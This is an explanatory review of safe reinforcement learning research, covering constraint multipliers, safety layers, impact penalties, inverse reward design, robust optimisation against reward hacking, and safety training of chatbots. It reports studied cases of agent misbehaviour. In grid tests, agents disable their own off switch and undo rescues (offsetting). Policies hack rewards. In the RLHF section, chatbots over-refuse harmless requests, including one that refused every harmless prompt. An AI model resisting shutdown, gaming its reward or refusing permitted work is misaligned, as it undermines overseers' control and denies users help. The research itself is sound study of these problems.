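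They solved the problem by making success a requirement too. The agent had to reach the goal in 99% of runs, and the multiplier on this requirement rose while the agent fell short of it. The agent then learned to reach the goal and meet the other five requirements. It learned fastest when the success multiplier also raised the weight on the ordinary task reward, which includes points for progress. The same method worked with four requirements on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

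The comparison with fixed weights is somewhat uneven because the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million steps each, while those in the weight search trained for only 3 million. Some of the 343 agents in the search might have succeeded with more training, but the search used about a billion steps in total without producing a successful agent.

### Safe agents that do little

Many later comparisons use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Simple robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards, and the simulator returns a cost for unsafe behaviour separately from the reward.

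In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) say that multiplier methods often produce agents that are either unsafe or accomplish very little, depending on how large the multipliers become. They also object to the usual budgets, such as the cost of 25 that researchers commonly allow in Safety-Gymnasium. A positive budget makes sense for battery use but not for catastrophic collisions. If designers adjust the budget until training goes well, they are tuning it much as they would a penalty weight.

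A budget of zero can keep an agent from learning its task. When Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used method, can't find a policy within budget close to the current one, it updates the policy only to reduce cost, regardless of the effect on the task. Suppose a room contains a reward and one dangerous action. The quickest way to reduce cost may be to stop entering the room, so the agent never learns to go in and avoid that action. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed fraction, such as 70%, of the largest cost reduction available, so that updates can also improve performance on the task. They proved that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their method approaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

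*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) shows how much reward a safer agent can lose. The agents had no stated budget and had to work out what was safe from 40 human demonstrations of each task. The table gives results for a task with boundaries to respect and one with buttons to press. ICRL and VICRL infer limits from the demonstrations, SAC-GAIL imitates them, and SafeQIL is the paper's own method.

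| Method | Boundary task: reward | Boundary task: cost | Button task: reward | Button task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 58.8 | 392 | 19.5 | 299 |
| ICRL (one of two settings) | 8.2 | 34 | −15.8 | 146 |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.9 | 34 | 0.1 | 98 |
| VICRL | 26.3 | 5 | −14.1 | 35 |
| SafeQIL | 27.1 | 29 | −3.8 | 70 |
| Human | 24.3 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

On the boundary task, ICRL and SAC-GAIL cut the cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agent with no safety measures probably earned much of its reward by ignoring the boundaries. A careful human scored only 24.3, slightly less than SafeQIL and VICRL. The results on the button task are more worrying. The human scored 14.1 with zero cost, so a safe solution existed, but none of the methods came close to it. VICRL reduced the cost the most, but its reward was well below zero.

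### Correcting unsafe actions

Penalties and multipliers both teach by experience, so an agent has to behave unsafely many times before it learns not to. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a "safety layer" that changes an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. They first recorded 1,000 runs of random actions for each task and used them to train a model of how an action changes a safety measurement c over one step:

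next c ≈ c + g × a

Here a is the action and g is the model's estimate of the action's effect in the current situation. If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer chooses the closest action whose predicted value stays within it. For example, suppose a cooling system is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and each unit of some control raises the temperature by half a degree. If the agent chooses 4 units, the predicted temperature is 26 degrees, so the layer reduces the action to 2 units. When an action has several components and at most one limit is binding, a short formula gives the correction.

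Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, in which touching a wall ended the run. For comparison, they trained agents with a fixed penalty for coming near a wall and tried six widths for the penalised zone. Agents still committed many violations with all six widths in every task, and the best width differed from task to task with no clear pattern. In the spaceship tasks, agents earned lower returns with the penalty than without it. With the safety layer, the agent never touched a wall in ten repetitions of each task. It also learned faster, because its runs no longer ended before it could find the target.

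The layer works when a single action can still prevent the harm. Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the walls to allow for the momentum of the ball and the spaceship. This is harder with a walking robot, because it may already be falling towards someone before any part of it gets too close. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to predict the worst harm that would follow an action if the robot then did its best to stay safe. A second network, the filter, changes the action as little as it can while keeping the predicted harm within the limit. The robot learns its task from the task reward alone, with the filter running.

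They tested this on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, walking near regions that represented people. The learned filter raised the share of runs in which the robot stayed out of these regions from 80.4% to 99.95%, and the robot kept 97% of its return. A hand-designed filter based on a simplified model of the robot was equally safe but kept 90%. When something pushed the robot at the start of the run, the learned filter raised the share of safe runs from 22% to 85%, but the return fell by about a third. Sometimes the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

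Training the filter still requires a weight to balance predicted harm against the size of the correction. In a simple test with a point that speeds up and slows down along a line, cutting the maximum weight to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%, while doubling it made almost no difference. A designer can therefore err on the high side, whereas in Roy and colleagues' search a weight could easily be too large or too small.

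### When a violation cancels other penalties

Another method treats each violation as though it might have ended the run. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used it in October 2026 to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk over Moon-like ground and move its arm to a target. At each step, the agent receives

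counted reward = (1 − δ) × reward

where δ is the probability of ending the run. It is zero when the robot is within all its limits. It rises to as much as 0.25 for breaking a soft limit, such as the one on speed, and is 1 for something like a fall. The same factor reduces all later rewards, so a violation normally costs the robot part of its future earnings.

But the factor also shrinks any penalties in the reward. Suppose that in one step the robot earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, a total of −2. If the same burst of power exceeds a limit on joint torque and δ is 0.25, the robot loses only 1.5 points. If δ is 1, it loses nothing. Violent movements tend to both use a lot of power and strain the joints, so the power penalty is weakest when it is most needed. The published roundabout reward had a similar flaw, because a crash stopped the car from losing any more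 points for delay.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solved this by making every term in the reward positive. The robot earns up to a fixed amount for low power, and this amount shrinks towards zero as power rises, instead of losing points for high power. Multiplying by (1 − δ) can then only lower what it earns. They derived the problem from the formula and did not train a robot with the ordinary penalties, so it isn't clear how much harm the flaw does in practice.

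The trained robot never fell, hit anything with its body or struck the ground too hard in 5,000 test runs. When trained without the soft limits, it reached its targets about as well but exceeded the torque limit on its knees 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.006% when trained with them. Even with the soft limits, it exceeded the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.6% of the time. Runs lasted 10 seconds and the furthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so the robot could reach those targets without speeding only by moving at the limit for the whole run. Because the speed limit was soft, the robot could exceed it at times to do better at the task.

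### Where fixed penalties still do well

A fixed penalty can be enough when the unsafe event ends the run. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large it has to be for the best policy to make the risk as small as possible, whatever the task. Suppose every run ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and the reward for each step lies between R_min and R_max. By taking a risk, an agent can gain at most the difference between these rewards at every step of the longest run. If the safer choice lowers the chance of an unsafe ending by at least C, a penalty P costs the risk-taker at least P × C on average. The safer choice therefore wins if

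P > (R_max − R_min) × D / C

where D is the expected length of the longest run. If steps earn between −1 and 0, D is 20 and C is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 40. In a less predictable environment, where the agent's choices change the risk by only 0.1, it has to exceed 200.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. This can't be true in general, since an agent needs no penalty to take a safe route that is also the quickest. In their own four-state example, some smaller penalties were enough. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty large enough for every task with rewards in the given range.

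Such a penalty doesn't make the agent stay still, because the theory assumes that an agent that never finishes loses an unlimited amount. An excessive penalty does slow learning. In a small grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, agents with small penalties ended up in the lava and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The best policy under this penalty is also extremely cautious, since it accepts any detour for the slightest reduction in risk. The penalty also treats all unsafe endings alike, although, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues note, breaking a vase is not as bad as hitting a baby.

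Since designers rarely know D and C, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty during training to the gap between the highest and lowest returns the agent has predicted so far. They tested this on a Safety Gym task, which they modified so that any collision ended the run. The agent crashed far less often than agents trained with a multiplier or with Constrained Policy Optimization, even though those had a budget of zero. It also earned less reward.

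A large fixed penalty can also work when some harm is unavoidable. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the moving point, some runs began with the point going too fast to stop in time. An agent with a large fixed penalty for the distance it overshot did as little harm as one with the learned filter.

Penalising a robot for coming close to obstacles can produce a wider safety margin than penalising only collisions. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026), Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. The arm could not sense the pillars, but it could learn where they were because they stood in roughly the same places every time. When the reward penalised only collisions, it did not favour a wide gap over a narrow one, and the arm passed an average of 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar. Hao then added a penalty that starts 80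 mm from a pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer, which increased the average gap to 47.9 mm.

The benefit appeared when Hao made the pillars thicker than in training. The table shows how often the arm reached its target without a collision.

| Reward | 30 mm radius (as in training) | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 25 times larger | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
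| Collision penalty 50 times larger | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Original collision penalty plus proximity penalty | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the collision penalty helped little because near misses still carried no penalty. A collision budget would probably have had the same weakness, since an arm that passes close to the pillars can stay within the budget during training, but Hao did not test this. The proximity penalty made the arm's path about 19% longer. The arm also follows the same path whatever the size of the pillars, so it can't adapt its margin.

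Dalal and colleagues' penalties for approaching a wall had failed at a similar task. One possible reason is that touching a wall ended their runs, while Hao's arm could pass through a pillar, lose some points and continue to the target. When Hao let collisions end the run in early trials, the arm without the proximity penalty collided every time. The penalties also had different shapes. Dalal and colleagues' agents lost the full amount as soon as they entered the penalised zone, and going deeper did not increase the penalty until they hit the wall, whereas Hao's arm lost more the closer it came.

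## Penalties for changing the environment

Hao's proximity penalty worked because the designer knew in advance that the arm might hit the pillars. A robot in an office can do damage in far more ways than anyone could list. Besides the broken vase, Amodei and colleagues mention a shorted electrical socket and damaged walls, and suggest penalising change to the environment in general. Such an impact penalty is a single surrogate term for every concern the user has not named.

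They expect most unplanned changes to be harmful, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Damage is also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold every omitted attribute constant relies on the same idea.)

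Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalty in this form:

reward = task reward − w × d(present state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares against, and d measures how far the present state is from it. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, which would rule out tasks that require permanent changes. For example, an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds, and the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

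The simplest choice for d is to count the differences between the two states. But the count depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could be described as constantly changing or as not changing at all. The count also barely distinguishes a box that the agent has slid across the floor from one that it has permanently wedged in a corner. Two research groups therefore measured what the agent could still do after changing the environment.

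### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states s:

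d = average of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(present; s))

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so they gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the consequence in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The older measure therefore penalizes both pushes equally, and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because it puts many more states out of reach, so the agent pushes the box to the right.

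When there are many similar objects, the average penalizes each successive loss less. In a room with ten vases and no discounting, breaking the first vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, breaking the second removes half of the rest, and so on. The penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but this requires someone to specify those states.

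Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one the agent learns Q(s, a), the best return it could still earn under that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these returns, compared with doing nothing:

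penalty = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Q(s, nothing)

Suppose an agent could still earn 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, but 4, 8 and 3 after knocking over a vase. The changes add up to 6 + 0 + 3 = 9, which is 0.375 of the do-nothing total of 24. Multiplying this by Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.25, so the agent walks around the vase unless the shortcut is worth more than that.

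Random rewards can protect a vase because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with almost any task in a factory, including the one the designer should have specified. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will notice their mistakes and correct the reward, so the agent mainly has to avoid damage that would make the correction useless. In the box grid, five random rewards were enough to keep the box out of the corner.

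### The vase on the conveyor belt

The baseline affects behaviour as much as the measure does. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the run began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

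In one of their tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. To compare the baselines, suppose the penalty depends only on whether the vase is whole or broken. A run lasts 20 steps, and a vase left on the belt breaks at step 5. The agent can take the vase off at step 1 and either leave it off or later put it back, in which case it breaks at step 10.

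With the first two baselines, the agent loses 2 points for each step in which the vase's condition differs from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 10 points for each action that changes whether the vase will break.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 18 | 40 |
| Lifts it off, then puts it back | 28 | 40 | 30 |
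| Nothing | −32 | 0 | 0 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as impact for the rest of the run. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because it penalizes the rescue only once and would penalize the agent again for undoing it.

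In another version of the example, the vase is replaced with a dish of sushi that a customer will eat at step 5, and the agent gets no reward for touching it. With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses 32 points if the customer eats the sushi and nothing if it takes the dish away, so it takes the dish. Preventing a change that somebody else wanted in this way is called interference. The other two baselines already include the customer eating the sushi, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the dish alone. If it takes the dish, it loses 32 points with the inaction baseline and 10 with the stepwise baseline.

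The stepwise baseline works only if the agent looks ahead. Just after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, just as if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks a few steps later, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. A comparison of the world immediately after each action would therefore miss the damage. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare how the world would develop after the action with how it would develop after doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing from then on.

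### Which combinations worked

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. With the inaction baseline, most versions of these measures led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability without discounting was an exception, because lifting a vase off a belt puts no state permanently out of reach and so there was no penalty to cancel. With the stepwise baseline, both measures produced the desired behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests.

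These results are the best case for each penalty, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A designer who could easily score behavior against those preferences would have less need for an impact penalty.

Turner and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time and tested each version in five grids. The agent had to avoid jamming a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

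| Version | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
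| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the last two tests, so in those cases the penalty itself caused the failures.

In the off-switch test, the run ends early unless the agent disables the switch in its first two steps. Disabling it increases what the agent can still achieve, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage it. The full method also penalises gains. The size of the penalty also depends on how far ahead outcomes are compared. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays on, and the discount is 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 249. The difference is therefore only 1 when outcomes are compared one step ahead, but about 250 when they are compared after the shutdown.

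Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage the agent from making improvements that people want. Like Turner and colleagues, they attribute much of the difference between the two measures to the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same baseline and treatment of gains.

### Agents that do nothing

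With the inaction and stepwise baselines, an agent that does nothing is never penalized. If the penalty in the example above were 60 points for each change to whether the vase breaks, the agent with the stepwise baseline would let it break. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for completing its task. When λ is above 1, it never reaches the goal. The delivery robot parked for the same reason when its penalty for close passes was too high.

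Lowering the weight solves this problem only where doing nothing is safe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a self-driving car with a stepwise baseline, for which the least disruptive action might be to stop steering. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash. If the penalty compares outcomes with that crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as damage, so the penalty wouldn't discourage it.

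A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a policy that is known to be safe, even if it does the task badly, and improving on it. But the designer then needs a safe policy for every task, and a general impact penalty was attractive because it might not depend on the task.

Another proposal is to penalise the agent's influence, its ability to cause changes, even if it never uses that ability. A cleaning robot would then have a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Amodei and colleagues considered a standard measure called empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to its future surroundings, but found it unsuitable in its usual form. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not.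 Penalising empowerment could even lead an agent to break a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

### SafeLife

The grids in these tests had at most dozens of states. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, so its exact form is impractical for much larger environments. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned estimate for each auxiliary reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. It is a grid game that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. A small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns 3 points for each live cell it adds in a blue area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, but many of them are fragile and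 close to where the agent works.

The game's impact score measures how much the green cells at the end of a run differ from those that would have been there without the agent. Because some levels are unpredictable, Wainwright and Eckersley compare 1,000 snapshots with the agent to 1,000 without it. They intend the score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, but that would be little evidence of whether it would protect anything else.

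In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had designed it to relate to green cells. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation, and then trained on the task with the penalty.

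| Task | Impact, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The penalty reduced impact in all four tasks and lowered task reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suspect that it sometimes helped the agent learn, as a shaping bonus would. They measured the results on the training levels, so the results look better than they would on new levels. In separate runs, impact rose with the number of training levels but stayed below that of agents without a penalty.

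They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the run. In the three tasks without random new cells, the penalty generally protected the green cells at least as well, but the agents earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, because most of the changes it was penalized for were not its own.

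The method was still sensitive to the penalty weight λ, which Turner and colleagues raised gradually to 0.1 in their main experiments. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave disappointing results, although adding more had helped in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### A test with language models

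There seem to be few tests of impact penalties on larger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) applied a penalty derived from attainable utility preservation to a language model playing text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people.

At each step the game offers about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rated how useful each would be. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The program chose the action with the highest value of

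usefulness − λ × Σ |score of the action − score of the baseline|

The method involved no training. After each step, it raised λ if the chosen action had caused avoidable violations above a target rate and lowered λ otherwise, much as the multiplier for a safety budget is adjusted. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of violations can't exceed the target as long as the baseline is always safe and its scores always differ from those of the other actions.

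They tested two games, playing each ten times per setting for 100 steps at a time. These are the results for *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward more. The violation counts came from further calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also determined the baseline, so the baseline's record was perfect by definition. Any violation the model missed would be absent from every row.

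The scores also measure something narrower than impact, because the five overseers judged named ethical concerns that someone had already listed as important. The penalty uses absolute differences, so an action that the overseers thought more honest than the baseline would be penalised for being more honest, just as attainable utility preservation penalises gains.

### Treating the reward as evidence

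Impact penalties leave the written reward as it is and add a reason for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead question the reward itself. In inverse reward design, the agent considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this one if each of them were correct:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training world)

The true return here is the total true reward that an agent following the written reward would earn in the world the designer had in mind. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

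If the designer pictured only dirt paths, grass and a target, a true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour in that world. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about which is right. To handle this, the agent samples plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them at each step. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the agent goes around the lava.

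Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid they called Lavaland. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test world was 5% lava. An agent that took the reward literally crossed lava when that was the shorter route. In the simple versions, where the agent could sense each type of terrain directly, inverse reward design reliably avoided lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious agent using inverse reward design went to the square that both sensors registered as the target.

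In the harder versions, the agent had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The agent assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, and it is harder to find such a sum that fits behaviour planned using those three categories.

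An agent that plans for the worst is too cautious because it avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They would prefer the agent to ask the designer about unfamiliar things, but they did not test this.

The method also needs a baseline. Adding 10 points to every outcome doesn't change which is best, so "the worst reward" is meaningless until the designer chooses an outcome to compare with. If the baseline is the agent's starting position, the agent tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using the typical features of a trip in the training world as the baseline, probably because the test world was so similar.

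Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward was right for the training world. If the reward led the agent to break a vase in that world, the agent would conclude that the designer didn't mind, but an impact penalty would still apply.

### Planning for every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, from April 2026, drops the assumption that the designer got the training world right. It requires only that the written reward and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that a base policy visits. The agent then looks for the policy that does best under the worst-case true reward with that correlation. It builds on *Correlated Proxies*, which used the same correlation to define reward hacking.

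The worst case has a formula. Scale both rewards so that the base policy averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let E be the new policy's average written reward, and let χ² measure how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. The new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy is then at least

r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

Suppose r is 0.6. A policy with E = 1 and χ² = 1.25 has a guaranteed gain of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A policy with E = 2 and χ² = 8 earns twice the written reward, but its worst case is 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. The subtracted term acts like an impact penalty whose baseline is the base policy's behavior instead of a state of the world. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

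In a traffic simulation, the written reward was based on vehicle speed and the true reward on commuting time. The table compares the new method with the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from the base policy but doesn't optimise for the worst case. The linear version is restricted to true rewards that are weighted sums of the written reward's features.

| Method | True reward | Worst case |
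|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Proxies* | 16.9 | −19,600 |
| Robust | 12.7 | −268 |
| Robust, linear version | 16.5 | −11,900 |

The robust policy earned a quarter less true reward but had a far better worst case. That worst case was still −268, and the base policy scores zero in both columns, so the robust policy isn't guaranteed to improve on the base policy. Its worst case was negative in all five environments, including one with a language model, where it was −0.1. The linear version did guarantee a small gain of 0.2 in the traffic environment, if the true reward was a weighted sum of the written features. With the features of the actual true reward, its worst case was −0.12.

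The designer must also choose r, and there is no principled way to find it. A low value allows for almost any true reward and makes the agent very cautious, while a high value makes it rely too much on the written reward. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had an unscaled true reward of −1,004. Training improved this to about −750 with r at 0.3 and about −733 with r at 0.4. The result at 0.1 was −1,428, and every value from 0.5 to 0.8 also did worse than the base policy.

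## Safety scores and refusals in chatbot training

A driving simulator can calculate a reward from positions and speeds, but no formula can calculate whether a reply to a question about sleeping pills is helpful or safe. Chatbot developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would think of a reply, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

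The agent here is a language model, and a run is usually a single reply. To build the reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a score R, and training adjusts the scores to predict people's choices as well as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 point for reply A predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and a lead of 3 points predicts 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University trained reward models that picked the same reply as people in only 76% to 78% of new pairs.

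The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits how far the chatbot can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Why refusing pays

A chatbot trained only to be helpful may explain how to make a bomb as readily as it answers a harmless question. The simplest remedy is to subtract a harm score, multiplied by a weight w, from the helpfulness score.

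A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it gets the best possible harm score on every prompt. It is also easy to learn, because the model can use the same sentence each time.

Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, an answer to a harmful request loses w points, and a refusal earns nothing. The chatbot often can't be sure which kind of request it has received. If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering earns (1 − p) − p × w points on average, which is better than refusing only when p is below 1 / (1 + w).

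| Penalty w | Answering pays if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

With a penalty of 99, the chatbot does best to refuse a request even if only 2% of the people who send it mean harm. That is the right decision if the harm is 99 times as bad as a missing answer. Refusing becomes over-refusal when the chatbot turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill (stop) a Python process because the question contains the word "kill".

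Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe the extreme case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. In a first training run, their chatbot got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

The cause was a gap in the human ratings. Annotators had rated four replies to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal marked as a bad reply. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. These safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a refusal to the worse replies for every harmless prompt.

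### A separate cost model

In early RLHF, annotators chose the better reply overall, so each had to weigh help against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues instead asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

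The helpfulness choices trained a reward model R, and the harmlessness choices trained a cost model C. Annotators also marked each reply as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. These labels gave the cost model a meaningful zero, with harmful replies above it and harmless ones below. Training then looks for the chatbot that solves

maximise average R subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. This is a safety budget, and the training program adjusts a multiplier to enforce it, as in the navigation tasks. Dai and colleagues would have liked to limit the cost of every reply, but found this impractical and used the average as a surrogate. As with the delivery robot's budget, good results can then offset bad ones. If d is zero, nine replies with a cost of −1 make room for one with a cost of 9.

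The Safe RLHF experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with no RLHF training, and ran three rounds of training. The second and third rounds added new prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Its Elo rating, based on human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. The original chatbot was weak, so both had plenty of room to improve.

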